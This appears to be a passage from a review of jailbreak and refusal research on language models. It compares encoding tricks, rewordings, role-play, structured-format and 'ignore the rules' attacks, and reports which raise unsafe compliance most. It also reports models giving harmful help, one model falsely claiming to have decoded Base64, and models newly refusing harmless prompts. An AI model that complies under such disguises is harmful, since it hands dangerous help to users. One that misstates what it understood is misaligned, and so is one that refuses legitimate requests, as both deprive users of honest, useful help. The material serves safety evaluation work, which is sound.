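Xie and colleagues counted any response that didn't give substantial help as a refusal, even a nonsense reply to an encoded request. Low compliance in the Morse code column may therefore not mean that a model declined to help. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the plain requests and about 2% of those in Morse code, almost certainly because it could not read them. GPT-4o could follow some of the codes, and it complied with requests in two of the four more often than with those in plain English, by 12 and 16 percentage points.

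### Refusal or misunderstanding?

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) labeled each response as harmful compliance, a safe response, a comprehension failure, or indeterminate if it was empty or garbled. A response counted as safe only if the model understood the request and gave no usable help. The judge model saw the original request, the altered version and the reply.

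A language model wrote the 300 seed requests, and a program altered each one using six fixed rules. Five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, answered every version once. Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful compliance, so the table lists it separately and averages the rates of the other four models. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Harmful, Mistral 7B | Harmful, other four | Not understood, Mistral 7B | Not understood, other four |
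|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.0 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Emoji | 98.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Lookalike Cyrillic letters | 58.7 | 6.4 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| Digits for letters | 8.3 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 24.5 |
| Base64 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 96.7 | 57.8 |
| Invisible characters | 82.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mixture | 12.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 22.4 |

Mistral 7B gave no harmful help when requests were encoded in Base64, but usually because it had failed to decode the text. A test that recorded only whether the model gave harmful help would therefore rate it as perfectly safe. The model often claimed to have decoded the text and then answered a different question, in one case giving a recipe for tomato sauce in reply to a request about attacking a database. Across all five models, plain requests drew harmful answers in 343 cases. When those requests were encoded in Base64, 299 of those cases became comprehension failures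 and only 34 became safe responses.

The four safer models still understood almost every request containing emoji or invisible characters, so the fall in their harmful compliance from 5.8% to below 1% reflects stronger refusal. The cause is uncertain because both versions also put the request inside a how-to question.

The labels are least reliable on the three hardest versions (digits, Base64 and the mixture). A human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 labels drawn at random from the whole set, but confirmed only 19 of the 29 comprehension failures checked on those versions. Of the other ten, six were safe responses, two were harmful and two were indeterminate. The judge probably overcounted comprehension failures. If two in every 29 of the 2,048 comprehension failures on those versions were harmful, the count of 74 harmful answers would be missing about 140 more, though two cases are too few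 for a firm estimate.

Maddula counted a short refusal as a safe response, even though it does not prove that the model had read the request. A model might refuse garbled text because it looks suspicious. Harmless requests altered in the same ways would have tested this, but the study did not include any.

Larger models may be able to read text with digits in place of letters and still refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave safe responses to 94% of the requests written this way and misunderstood 4%. Maddula reports this model separately because its settings changed partway through the run.

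### No single worst wording

Zhou and colleagues tested requests in their original form and in four rewordings that preserved normal language, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. None of the rewordings was consistently more dangerous than the original. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and in five of those six the rewording produced fewer unsafe answers.

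Answers to individual requests still changed from safe to unsafe. The first three columns below show the percentage of the 370 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless prompts that the model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Plain | Worst single form | Any of five forms | Harmless, newly refused |
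|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18.0 |

In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no single rewording produced more unsafe answers than the plain requests did. But nearly twice as many requests failed in at least one form as in the plain form alone, because different requests failed under different wordings. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the increase, since repeating the plain requests on two of the other models produced no new failures. Rewrites that lost the harmful meaning weren't the main cause either. Leaving them out lowered the share of requests that failed in at least one form only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

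The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. Rewording made models newly refuse 6% to 18% of these, and newly comply with 5% to 13% of the harmful requests. The two collections cover different topics, so the rates are not directly comparable. They suggest that rewording makes a model's decisions less consistent in both directions, rather than only weakening refusal.

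Zhou and colleagues had no label for misunderstanding, but their judge assessed separately whether a response refused and whether it gave usable harmful content, so a reply could do neither. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, translation into Chinese lowered refusals from 71.4% to 58.6% and harmful answers from 14.9% to 7.8%. Replies that did neither therefore rose from at least 14% to at least 34%. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have suggested that translation made this model more dangerous.

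Those extra replies could be misunderstandings, harmless general answers, or answers that the 256-token limit on every reply cut off before they reached harmful detail.

### The MLCommons benchmark

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested stronger disguises on newer models. They chose 264 requests from AILuminate, the benchmark used in the poetry experiment, with 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent these to eight open-weight models, both plainly and inside published jailbreaks, and reported results for eleven attacks. They keep the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them and users cannot copy them.

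The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate before attack − safe-response rate under attack.

Across all the models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The share of safe responses therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model was safer under attack. Each attacked response counts separately, so the number of attacks does not inflate the result.

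The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller ones averaged about 21 points, which, given the overall average, implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. Eight models are too few to establish an effect of size. One of the smaller three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also at a disadvantage because the team had used it to choose attack settings and to generate one of the attacks.

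The rate of unsafe responses also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. The low rate for encoding may again partly reflect models that could not read the request, because the only verdicts were "violating" and "non-violating", and a confused reply counted as non-violating.

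A model can have a negative gap even if some attacks succeeded. If encoded requests almost always fail on a model, they can outweigh a successful role-play attack in its average. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by type of attack, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

#### Why were three models safer under attack?

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, but their results do not distinguish between them. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to interpret the altered prompts. The judge may have missed harmful content in disguised replies. Or the models may have recognised signs of a jailbreak and refused for that reason, whatever the prompt asked for.

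The last explanation fits cases where a strange wrapper makes a model more cautious, as emoji seem to have done for the Gemma models in Maddula's test. This caution would protect against known attacks, but the model might also refuse a harmless request in the same wrapper. Wrapping harmless requests in the eleven attacks would show whether it does. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two causes of refusal separately in future.

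#### Results by type of harm

The attacks had the greatest effect on the requests that models normally refuse most reliably. For five of the eleven categories, the table shows the gap in percentage points, followed by the percentages of unsafe responses to plain and attacked requests.

| Type of harm | Gap | Plain | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
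| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

Maple and colleagues explain that an attack can reduce refusals most in categories where models initially refuse almost every request, because compliance has less room to rise where models already comply often.

The way the requests were chosen makes these baselines harder to interpret. The team screened thousands of candidates on 12 models and kept only requests that had drawn at least two unsafe responses, or about one in six. Yet in the benchmark itself, the violent-crime requests drew only 3 unsafe responses out of 192. The screening models may have been less safe, and the judge may also have wrongly labeled some of their responses unsafe.

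#### How far to trust the judge

An ensemble of language models judged each response, scoring it from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measured whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gave practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counted as unsafe, so a response could be unsafe for endorsing a crime even if it didn't explain how to commit it.

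The judge labelled as safe 16.4% of the responses that humans had labelled unsafe, and labelled as unsafe 37.9% of those that humans had labelled safe. The second error rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because it would produce a reported unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, and the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The human-labelled sample, 859 responses to jailbreak prompts, was probably harder to judge than the full set and may have contained fewer plain refusals.

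The true error rate is therefore unknown. If the judge wrongly flagged safe replies to attacks about eight or nine points more often than safe replies to plain requests, that alone could produce the whole average gap, though it would not easily explain the 21-point gap on the smaller models. The human labels are also limited, because nine people labelled the first 40 responses but only one person labelled the rest.

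The benchmark excludes requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, because the AILuminate standard allows full answers on these topics if the model adds a disclaimer. An attack could at most remove the disclaimer. The team also built a twelfth attack, from a category called "Content Framing & Deception", but dropped its results after finding a limitation in the judge. Its name suggests that this category is the closest to the excuses and cover stories used in persuasion experiments, so the benchmark provides little evidence about those.

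### Alarming words and harmful meaning

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that refusal depended more on whether a request was harmful than on its vocabulary. The paper tested whether models often answered harmful requests without alarming words and refused harmless requests that contained them, as would be expected if refusal depended mainly on surface form.

Kwon made a list of trigger words about topics such as violence, weapons, drugs and hacking, and fixed it before looking at any results. The experiment used four groups of 120 prompts. Two came from AdvBench, one with trigger words and one without. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, where they sound alarming, and from Alpaca, where they do not. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal rates were:

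| Prompts | Alarming wording | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Qwen refused every harmful request whether or not it contained a trigger word. A small effect can't be detected when the model refuses everything, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size. It refused only 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, far less than its rate for harmful requests in ordinary language. A model that reacted mainly to words should have shown the opposite pattern.

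Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of refusal. For SmolLM2, the coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words, so harm multiplied the odds by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7. For Qwen, they were 5.12 and 2.20. Qwen's coefficient for harm is hard to interpret, because an ordinary fit makes this coefficient infinitely large when a model refuses every harmful request. The finite figure must depend on a penalty that keeps the estimates small.

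These results are good evidence that refusal is more than a keyword filter, even in very small models. They are weaker evidence about what happens when someone rewords a request, because the two harmful groups contained different requests, which may also have differed in topic and severity. Although Kwon describes the test as stripping trigger words from harmful prompts, no prompts were edited.

The requests without trigger words also made their harmful aims plain, using words that were not on the list. One asked about destroying a boss's car and another about insider trading. By contrast, Sorokoletova and colleagues found that swapping harmful terms in and out of the same poems and prose requests often changed the outcome. The two findings are compatible if refusal depends on how openly a request expresses its harmful aim, since a request can do that without any particular alarming word.

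Alarming words had a clearer effect on harmless prompts. Qwen refused 8% of those without such words and 59% of those with them. Kwon treats this difference as an upper limit on the words' effect because the two groups came from different collections and also differed in style.

### The newest models

None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading commercial models of late 2026. The results may not apply to those models, whether they showed refusal failing or holding. Developers also run their own jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on an earlier model in the Astra series, has separate evaluations for static jailbreaks and for attacks spread over several turns. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the next card, also covers jailbreak robustness. Such scores can show the effect of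 wording only if the developer also reports results for the same requests in plain form.

Refusal results also depend on which version of a model researchers test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the released product's full safeguards refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. An early version without the separate classifiers that detect dangerous biology rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The test did not compare wordings, but it found that a product can refuse reliably while the model inside it does not. A rewording experiment on a commercial chatbot therefore measures the model and its outer filters together, whereas most experiments on open-weight models measure the model alone.
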